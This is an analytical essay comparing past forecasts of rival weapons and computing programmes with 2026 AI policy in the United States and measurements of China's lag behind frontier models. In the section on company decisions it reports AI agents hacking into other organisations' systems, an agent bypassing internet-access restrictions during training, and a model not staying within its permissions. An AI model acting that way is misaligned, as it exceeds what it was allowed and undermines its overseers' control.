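| Actual first test | | August 1949 |

The CIA's estimate of when the Soviet Union would have the bomb became less accurate over time. In October 1946 its Office of Reports and Estimates expected the bomb between 1950 and 1953. In July 1948 the agency's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and described mid-1950 as only "remotely possible". The Soviet Union tested its first bomb about 14 months later, on 29 August 1949. Analysts had repeated the 1953 date five days before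 the test, and the historian William Burr (2009) found that they also repeated it on 20 September, three weeks after it.

Their main reason was uranium. Groves had quietly bought up 97% of the world's known supply, and pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little of its own. But nobody had looked very hard for uranium before the war, because it had few uses besides making yellow pigment. It turned out to be fairly plentiful in low-grade ore, and by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals.

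Steury describes the CIA's evidence of this. In January 1947 a source in a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. American factories made only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use except in extracting uranium metal, and the quantity implied that the Soviets could be producing up to 60 tons of the metal a month. In June 1947 analysts worked out that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they rejected the idea because the Soviets didn't have enough uranium to run them.

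When the analysts raised their estimate of Soviet uranium in 1948, they increased the number of bombs they expected by 1955 but did not change the expected date of the first one. If a shortage of uranium had been holding the Soviets back, the higher estimate should have brought that date forward.

Soviet spies had also obtained a great deal of information from the American and British programmes. In 1943 they reported that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium, which could fuel a bomb. Soviet physicists had believed that reactors needed enriched uranium, which is far harder to make. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviets a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb. American analysts didn't allow for any of this, and as late as 1950 they thought the Soviets had gained nothing from penetrating the Manhattan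 Project.

But espionage explains only part of the CIA's error of about 46 months. Burr says it saved the Soviets a year or two, and Ord reports the same range as a common estimate. Without spies, then, the test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951, still roughly two to three years before the CIA's date of mid-1953.

Some of the rest came from other kinds of borrowing. The Soviets recruited German specialists and seized German uranium, which the head of their programme said brought forward their first plutonium reactor by about a year. After Hiroshima they also knew that a bomb would work, so they could spend enormous sums without worrying that the idea was a mistake.

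Groves considered copying and still overestimated how long the Soviets would take. In June 1948, as War on the Rocks recounts, he told the American public that they would need at least ten years even if the United States had sent them complete blueprints at the end of the war. He had talked to industrialists, one of whom thought the Soviets would take five years just to develop a barrier used in one of the enrichment plants. Gordin thinks Groves was right about which obstacles would slow the Soviets down most. But Groves left out Stalin, who could strip factories from Eastern Europe and starve the civilian economy to get a bomb sooner.

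Gordin finds that people with more access to secret information tended to give later dates for a Soviet bomb, and so were further from the truth. One likely reason is that Groves knew about the uranium monopoly and most outside commentators didn't. The monopoly did hamper the Soviets, but he seems to have given it too much weight.

American officials were slow to rebuild the intelligence organisation that had tracked Germany because they thought they had plenty of time. Houghton describes a vicious circle in which poor intelligence produced reassuring estimates, which made better intelligence seem less urgent. The CIA's office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

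A few officials had prepared for the forecast to be wrong. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted a way to detect foreign tests, and the Air Force had begun routine flights with filters to catch radioactive dust. On 3 September 1949 one of its planes picked up debris between Japan and Alaska. President Truman announced the Soviet test 20 days later.

The Soviet Union got the bomb four years after the United States, but its bomb changed the policies of both countries. According to Burr, it was one of the reasons for NSC 68, an American report of April 1950 that called for a huge increase in military spending. It also made Stalin more willing to back North Korea's invasion of the South. An analyst who cared only about who would be first would have stopped paying attention to the Soviet Union in August 1945.

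### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

During the war, American intelligence dismissed Japan as an atomic rival. Houghton lists its reasons as too little raw material, too little industry and too few qualified scientists. Similar reasons lay behind the bad forecasts about the Soviet Union, but for Japan they led to the right answer. Japanese experts had themselves concluded in 1943 that a bomb might take them ten years or more. So resources can be a good guide to what a country will achieve, provided that nobody has badly miscounted them and the country can't get what it lacks elsewhere.

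Four decades later, Western governments made the opposite mistake and overrated Japan. In 1982 its Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason, understand ordinary speech and translate between languages. The researchers bet on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. They also designed special machines to carry out many of these deductions at once.

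Japanese companies were then beating American ones in cars and memory chips, so the plan sounded believable. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck presented it as a challenge to American leadership in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*. The United States, Britain and the European Community all started large computing programmes within about two years. Fear of Japan helped supporters of these programmes get funding, though it wasn't the only motive, especially in Europe.

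| Programme | Period | Approximate budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982 to 1992 | a little over ¥50 billion, or about $400 million at 1992 exchange rates |
| Strategic Computing (United States) | 1983 to 1993 | $1 billion |
| Alvey (Britain) | 1983 to 1988 | £350 million, including £150 million from industry |
| ESPRIT, first phase (European Community) | 1984 to 1988 | 1.5 billion European currency units, half from industry |

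The sums aren't strictly comparable, because some include what companies paid and others don't. Even so, the American programme alone cost at least twice as much as the Japanese one.

The Japanese researchers built working parallel machines and a good deal of software. But ordinary microprocessors improved so quickly that companies had little reason to buy special hardware, and few programmers wanted to switch to logic languages. Handwritten rules also coped badly with the variety of real speech and situations. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners. Strategic Computing didn't produce thinking machines either, although it funded useful work on parallel computing.

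Unlike the German programme, the Japanese one was public. Foreign governments could read its aims, look up its budget and visit its researchers. Even so, neither they nor the Japanese knew whether logic programming would lead to machines that could hold a conversation.

### Three kinds of error

The judges went wrong in a different way each time:

- **Overestimating a rival whose work is hidden.** The Americans treated their ignorance of the German programme as a reason to assume the worst. This was sensible as a precaution, but the longer they went without evidence of a large German effort, the more they should have spent on finding out whether there was one.
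- **Underestimating a rival that can copy.** American analysts asked how long the Soviets would take to repeat the Manhattan Project, starting from what they had. They should also have asked what the Soviets could steal, seize or learn from the fact that somebody else had succeeded.
- **Mistaking a declared ambition or a budget for capability.** Western governments took Japan's plan as evidence of what Japan would be able to do. A working prototype that did something useful outside the laboratory would have been much better evidence.

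Guarding against all of these mistakes at once is hard. An official who learned from Germany to discount every hidden rival would have worried even less about the Soviet Union. Someone who remembered the Soviet bomb might have paid for three more programmes to match Japan's.

The consequences of being wrong also differ. If Germany had been close to a bomb and the Allies had ignored it, the Allies might have lost the war. The Manhattan Project cost about as much as nine days of American war spending, so it could have been worth the money even if a German bomb was unlikely. That argument is weaker when the precaution is dangerous, as it would be if a government sped up its AI programme and cut back on safety because of a rival that wasn't racing.

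### How much the cases can teach about AI

Three cases can't show how often such judgements fail, especially as these are well known partly because the judgements were wrong. American intelligence was right about Japan's bomb, and it announced China's first nuclear test in 1964 a few weeks beforehand. The German and Soviet cases also involve the same weapon and some of the same people, so they are hardly independent. But the cases do show that well-informed people with access to secrets can be wrong by years in either direction.

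AI is easier to observe than the bomb was, in that foreign researchers can test a model the day a company releases it. The CIA had no agents inside the Soviet Union and had to rely on tracking shipments of calcium. It is hard to imagine misjudging a released model by nearly four years. But companies choose what to release and when, and may have a better model that only their own staff can use. Gordin compares this corporate secrecy to military secrecy because in both cases forecasters each hold different pieces of private information.

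The people making these judgements may also have a stake in the answer. Gordin writes that the American Air Force, which would deliver nuclear weapons, expected a Soviet bomb soon, while the Navy, which may have feared becoming obsolete, expected it much later. An AI company that wants subsidies or lighter regulation has a similar reason to believe that its foreign rival is close behind.

Private development probably makes copying easier. Ord doubts that companies in peacetime could keep secrets that the Manhattan Project couldn't keep in wartime. Even with security as tight as Los Alamos had, he expects key ideas to reach rivals within about two months to two years. A rival may not need spies if it can use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a better one. Underestimating a rival that can copy may therefore be the easiest of the three errors to make about AI.

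It is also less clear what people are predicting when they forecast transformative AI than it was with the bomb. Gordin points out that "having the bomb" could mean knowing how to make one, running a reactor, carrying out a test or owning a stockpile, and that forecasters who all said "five years" often meant different things. But a nuclear test at least leaves radioactive dust as evidence. If a country built transformative AI, experts could still be arguing months later about whether it had.

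## The United States: whether the actor is the state or the company

Almost everyone agrees that the United States matters in the development of transformative AI. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score for each model. By that score, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. It is harder to decide whom to approach there. The president, Congress, the state legislatures and about half a dozen companies can all affect what happens next, and in 2026 they often pursued different goals.

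### How often the leading model changes

OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026, which held the top score for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days.

The companies' positions are steadier than this makes them look. o1 took over from another OpenAI model, o1-mini, so OpenAI led for 194 days before Google DeepMind passed it in March 2025. Epoch also treats any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error. In June 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro led with 161.3 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 161.0, but either score could easily be off by three points.

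The country's position is even steadier. Only one developer can be first, so a country's chance of being first is the sum of its companies' chances. The invented figures below show what might happen if company B released a much better model than anyone expected.

| Developer | Chance of being first, before | Chance of being first, after |
|---|---|---|
| American company A | 35% | 21% |
| American company B | 25% | 45% |
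| American company C | 20% | 16% |
| **United States** | **80%** | **82%** |
| All other countries | 20% | 18% |

B gains 20 points, but 18 of them come from other American companies, so the United States gains only 2. A funder who had backed A as the likely winner would now be backing the runner-up, but a funder who had chosen to work on the United States would have no reason to switch countries.

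The total is less steady when something affects all the American companies at once. An electricity shortage or a strict national law could lower all three companies' chances, and the country's chance would fall by the sum of the losses.

### From 72 projects to a handful

The list of possible winners used to look much longer. Baum (2017), of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, searched for every active project trying to build AI that could reason across a wide range of subjects. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* was the first survey of its kind. It found 45 projects, according to Menchaca, who used the dataset in a University of Mississippi paper. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the exercise and found 72 projects across 37 countries.

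Both surveys relied on what the projects had published about themselves, which was sometimes incomplete. For example, most of the corporate projects didn't mention profit as a goal, though it presumably was one for many of them.

The surveys counted projects by their aims, so a small academic group counted the same as OpenAI. Epoch AI ranks models by their results, and very few developers are close to the top. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each held the lead at some point since February 2024. Two other American companies, Meta and xAI, are some way behind. Their April 2026 models, Muse Spark and Grok 4.3 Beta, scored about 7 and 12 points less than GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same month. According to Epoch, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so those gaps equal roughly six and eleven months of progress.

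The other projects on the 2020 list may still be running. But someone who used that list to decide where to work would have had 37 countries to consider, most with almost no chance of producing the first transformative system. Getting to know the senior staff of five companies is much more practical.

### What the companies decided

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had hacked into other organisations' systems. Both companies then held back some of their work.

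OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It said in *Path to Astra* that it had also kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. At the end of the month, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

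On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent in a training run bypassed restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training of its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

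No federal law required any of this. The companies found the problems in their own systems, decided how serious they were and chose when to stop. An outsider who had persuaded OpenAI's managers in 2025 to take such incidents seriously could have had more effect in those weeks than most members of Congress.

But a company can pause for two weeks and still expect to be competitive, because two weeks is under a third of the median time that a model stays in the lead. Six months is over three times the median, so several rivals would probably overtake a company that paused for that long alone. The events of 2026 are good evidence that companies will pause briefly after an embarrassing incident, but much weaker evidence that one would pause for long enough to solve a hard safety problem.

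### What the federal government decided

The federal government had already shown in June that it could overrule a company. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., it received a Commerce Department order to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't reliably separate foreign nationals from other users, so it switched off both models for all its customers. By 9:59 that evening, programs that tried to use the models got an error message. AI Central's *Grounded* describes these events hour by hour.

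The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safety restrictions. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* that Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor and that competing models had it too. Anthropic complied with the order, though Stan (2026) reports in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the company called it disproportionate.

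Federal officials can take a released model off the market in under five hours without a new law. The order let them stop people from using Fable 5, but it gave them no say in how Anthropic would train its next model.

In September President Trump took a much gentler approach. He and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to:

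- monitor its models during training and use, including for hacking and for help with biological or chemical weapons;
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works;
- have an independent outsider assess it as well;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing all this.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* points out that the accord isn't legally enforceable. The head of Microsoft attended the meeting without signing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, so a company could choose a lenient auditor and still keep its promise. But the signatories accepted that legislators might later turn these steps into law, which could make the accord more important than it looks.

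The administration has since created two bodies to coordinate its work on AI. In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, which Jay Clayton will lead, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its report on risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. Judging by the duties listed in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it is mainly meant to coordinate prosecutions and stop foreigners and criminals from misusing American AI. Neither body's job includes approving models before release.

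Trump has also influenced companies less formally. Jensen Huang resigned as head of the chip designer Nvidia on 12 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board said five days later that it didn't intend to bring him back, but reinstated him after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors to do so. Such influence wouldn't appear on a government organisation chart, and it may disappear when the president changes.

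### Congress and the states

Congress could give federal officials permanent powers over developers, but it hasn't yet. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Several bills are circulating, but legislators haven't agreed on which to pass. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) lists independent evaluation, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" among the leading proposals.

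Democrats will also need Republican votes. They will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to support one. If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress could override him only with two-thirds of each house. With everyone voting, that would take up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. It may therefore be more useful to persuade a few moderate Republicans than the Democrats who write the bills.

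The states have moved faster. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which its governor signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. Several of the leading companies are based in California, so they can't easily ignore it.

Trump's administration has tried to override state AI laws with an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement. None of these is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But pressure can change state law without a federal statute. After xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker version before any court had ruled. A company and the federal government were on the same side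 against a state government, so it would be misleading to describe the dispute as government against company.

Congress may settle whether states can set their own AI rules. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have stopped states from adding their own rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who wrote it with the Republican Jay Obernolte, now wants it to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Her change would preserve stricter state laws that people had spent years on, which the original bill could have replaced with a weaker federal law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel where a technology lobbyist argued for one consistent national standard, while a Republican legislator from Utah objected to blocking state laws for even three years.

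### Which country Google DeepMind belongs to

Google DeepMind is hard to assign to one country. It is based in London, but the American company Google bought the original DeepMind in 2014. Epoch lists Google DeepMind as American.

This choice makes a big difference to the first-builder argument, which judges a country by its chance of being first. If company C in the table above were Google DeepMind, the United States would have an 80% chance before B's release under Epoch's rule. Going by location instead would lower the American chance to 60% and raise Britain's by 20 points. Britain would go from negligible to at least a quarter as important as the United States, though only the method of counting had changed.

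Legal control doesn't settle the matter either. British law applies to DeepMind's London offices and staff, so Parliament could require safety tests on work done there. But Google's directors are in the United States, where federal officials can pressure them. If the Commerce Department sent Google an order like the one it sent Anthropic, DeepMind's British employees might lose access to a model they had helped build. Lawyers could dispute whether a model made in London is an American export, but Google might well comply before contesting the order, as Anthropic did.

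Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said that the June shutdown had affected British customers and raised the issue of technological sovereignty, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*.

A more useful question is which government could change a particular decision. The US government probably has the most control over whether Google DeepMind releases a model, but the British government may have more influence over how its researchers test one. Someone who wants to affect the testing could reasonably work in Britain, even if the company is listed as American.

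### Whether the state will take over

Trump wants companies to police themselves. The accord makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta welcomed it as a starting point for standards across the industry. Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told Associated Press that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful, because their behaviour is harder to understand. She wants compulsory audits for that reason. Without such audits, the companies' employees know far more than officials do, which is one practical argument for treating companies as the main actors.

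Senator Elizabeth Warren thinks technology billionaires can't be trusted to police themselves. She may be right, but her argument is about who should decide and doesn't show that anyone else is deciding now.

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the state to take control of AI development late. His *Situational Awareness* predicted in 2024 that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that the American government would have some form of project to build advanced AI by 2027 or 2028 because no start-up could handle superintelligence safely. Nick Bostrom also thought a government might seize a project shortly before it succeeded. On this view, officials leave companies alone while AI is mostly a commercial product, then step in once it looks like a weapon.

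The Fable 5 order fits that pattern, since officials acted within days when they thought a model's safeguards against misuse could fail. The accord fits less well. The administration signed it after AI agents had hacked real organisations, which was a better excuse for taking control than a disputed jailbreak, yet it still let the companies police themselves. Running an AI project would also be much harder than switching off a model. The government would need the companies' engineers and data centres, and would have to keep rival firms' staff working together.

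Whether to work on a company or the government depends heavily on how likely a takeover is. Suppose a funder can support safety work at a company with a 30% chance of being first, or work on the federal government, which can reach all the American companies and so covers an 80% chance. If the companies are still in charge when the crucial decisions come, the company work would improve the odds of a good outcome by 8 percentage points whenever that company is first, and the government work by 1 point whenever any American company is. If the government has taken over by then, the figures are 2 and 6. With q as the chance of a takeover, the expected gains in points are:

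company work = 0.3 × (8 − 6q)

government work = 0.8 × (1 + 5q)

| Chance of a takeover | Company work | Government work |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.40 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 2.04 | 1.60 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 2.80 |

The two options are equally good when q, the chance of a takeover, is about 28%. These inputs are also invented, but they show how turnover among the leading models affects the choice. If the company fell behind and its chance of being first halved to 15%, government work would be better whenever q was above about 8%. Someone who works on a single company therefore needs to be fairly confident both that the state will stay out and that the company will stay near the front.

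Some work would be useful whether the government or a company runs the project. If the government took over a company's project, it would probably keep many of the same engineers and start from the same model. Good protection against theft, or a reliable way to test whether the model follows instructions, would remain in place.

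## China today: how far behind the leading models it is

On Epoch AI's index, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. For 2026, estimates of the gap range from a couple of weeks to nine months.

The size of the gap matters because some people want to use it to decide how careful the United States can be. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in September that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer.

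### How to measure a lag

Anyone measuring a lag has to choose tests, turn each model's results into a score, and find out how long ago a frontier model first reached the trailing model's score.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does the scoring with a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

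p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. It can then compare models that were given different tests, because the estimates account for how hard each test was.

CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 extra points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

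Finding the date is hard because companies release models every few weeks or months and two models rarely get exactly the same score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, describes three ways to estimate it. The first is to count from the frontier model that scored just below the follower, which overstates the lag. The second is to count from the one that scored just above, which understates it. The third, which scaling01 prefers, is to fit a smooth line through the scores and read the date off that.

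The estimated lag depends heavily on which American model we count from. Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. That put it between GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released that November). Kimi K2.6 was over eight months behind counting from GPT-5, but only five counting from Gemini 3 Pro. Drawing a straight line between the two American models' scores and release dates gives a lag of just under seven months.

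The measured lag also depends on whether it is calculated only on release days. If a Chinese company matches a six-month-old American model and no Chinese company releases anything better for three months, the lag grows to nine months. Epoch's average of seven months includes this growth between releases. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model and counts back to the last day when the leading American model was no more than one index point better. The daily lag ranged from four to 14 months, peaking in May 2024, just before a Chinese model passed GPT-4, which was by then 14 months old.

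### DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. CAISI used nine tests in five fields and weighted each field equally. In its own report, DeepSeek used a different set of tests, on which the model did about as well as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were then about two months old.

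So one model was either two months behind or eight, depending on who chose the tests. CAISI's results on six of its nine tests help to explain this:

| Test | Task | Public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | school competition maths | yes | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | yes | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing faults in real software | yes | 74% | 81% |
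| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking challenges | yes | 32% (estimate) | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract puzzles | no | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench | rewriting programs in another language | no | 44% | 78% |

DeepSeek's model did much worse than GPT-5.5 on both of the tests that aren't public, as we would expect if its developers had trained it to do well on public ones. But the biggest gap was on the hacking challenges, which are public, so the difficulty of a test seems to matter too. In competition maths both models got nearly everything right, so GPT-5.5 could not have done much better than DeepSeek's model.

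CAISI's figure deserves more weight than DeepSeek's because CAISI committed to its tests beforehand, whereas a company can leave out results it doesn't like.

Epoch's estimate for about the same time looks much lower. Epoch found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. The leading open-weight models in those months, such as Kimi K2.6, were Chinese, so this is close to a measure of China's lag. It would miss any better Chinese model that was closed, which may matter more now that Alibaba has released its large Qwen 4 model without publishing the weights.

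The four-month estimate relies on a generous rule. Epoch recalculated its index many times on random resamples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. A model could therefore count as caught up while probably still being worse. When Epoch required the best estimate of the open-weight model's score to be higher than the leader's, the lag rose to six months.

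Epoch also gave the average gap as 8 index points, which is about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. Epoch's data can therefore support estimates of four, six or seven months, and the higher estimates are close to CAISI's eight. Both organisations put the best Chinese model of April near GPT-5.

The next leading Chinese model was GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and similar at hacking to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Z.ai had claimed that its model fell between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

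Small details of a test can also affect the scores. In its maths tests, CAISI gave the models a prompt that Z.ai had written, and reported that scores were 5–10% lower without it.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro only on hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts them four to seven months behind the leading models. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

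AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, with five attempts at each, on which GLM-5.2 was four months behind and DeepSeek's model was five. The second was a series of simulated networks that a model had to break into without help. The best-known network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as a model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek's model was more than seven months behind on it, because it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier of hacking even when it was new.

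AISI regards the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. It also warns against applying its results beyond hacking. It compared the Chinese models with American ones released up to February 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. A Chinese company that matches a February model in June won't necessarily match an April model in August.

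### Kimi K3, from July to November

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. Until then, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind.

The lowest estimate of the year came next, in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, which put the gap at a couple of weeks in its headline. It cited Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who had written that China had caught up. It also noted that Kimi K3 was behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score.

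Kimi K3's third place was impressive, but the gap was at least five weeks, not two. Anthropic had released Fable 5, which scored higher, on 9 June, at least five weeks before Kimi K3 came out. Even that figure comes from counting back to the model just above Kimi K3, a method that understates the lag.

Kimi K3 did less well on other tests. It scored 1,679 to Fable 5's 1,631 in the front-end ranking, which depends on which model's work people prefer. The Decoder compared this with Kimi K3's result on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of expert-level maths problems. Kimi K3 solved about 39% of them, while some American models solved close to 90%.

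UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows Kimi K3 far behind the best American models, though it gives no lag in months. In the multi-step test The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The testers also gave it 41 known weaknesses in the software behind the Chrome browser. It never managed to run its own code on the target, which is the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41.

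In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thought Kimi K3 was at least four months behind the leading models overall, and guessed six. He also thought it did better on tests than in practical use. This is one person's judgement, but it fits the mixed results better than the claim that the model has caught up.

By September Kimi K3 had dropped to ninth on Artificial Analysis's index because other companies had released newer models. Rank is a poor measure of how far behind a model is. If several companies each release a slightly better model in the same month, a follower can drop six places while falling only a few weeks further behind.

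At the end of November the gap looked much larger. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's index with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, also behind models from OpenAI, Google and Meta.

Tom's Hardware also reports that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, estimated in September that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and that Epoch put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware itself suggests that the gap could grow to nine months as American companies make distillation harder and officials restrict access to chips, but nobody seems to have measured a gap that large in 2026.

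| Source of estimate | Chinese models | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | its own selection | about 2 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | five fields | about 8 |
| Epoch AI | best open-weight models, January to May | many fields | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June | several fields | about 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June | hacking | about 4 |
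| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | hacking | 4 to 7 |
| thezvi | Kimi K3, July | personal judgement | at least 4, probably 6 |
| Mozilla, via Tom's Hardware | open-weight models, September | not given | 3 to 6 |
| Epoch AI, via Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3, autumn | not given | 6 to 7 |

### Why percentages can mislead

Some people measure the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, put it at 6% in June 2026. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. If both figures measure the same thing, the gap halved in four months, but China's lag in time may not have halved, or even changed.

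Suppose a Chinese model always gets the score that the leading American model got six months earlier:

| Date | American model | Chinese model | Gap in percentage points | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2030 | 70% | 40% | 30 | 6 months |
| July 2030 | 88% | 70% | 18 | 6 months |
| January 2031 | 96% | 88% | 8 | 6 months |
| July 2031 | 99% | 96% | 3 | 6 months |

The gap shrinks from 30 points to 3 only because the American model already answers almost every question correctly, so its score can barely rise. If the testers then switched to a harder test, on which the models scored 60% and 25%, the gap would jump to 35 points. A newspaper could use these accurate scores to report that China had nearly caught up in July and fallen far behind in August, even though it was six months behind the whole time.

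Something like this may have happened in the autumn of 2026. Seven weeks after the report of a 3% gap, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on Artificial Analysis's index was 28% below Fable 5.2's. Artificial Analysis had recently changed the index, and Chinese models did slightly worse on some of the tests it added, including one on how often a model makes things up. American companies had also released better models. Without scores for the older models on the new index, we can't tell how much each change contributed to the gap.

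To convert the 18-point gap between 65 and 47 into months, we need to know when an American model would first have scored 47 on the revised index.

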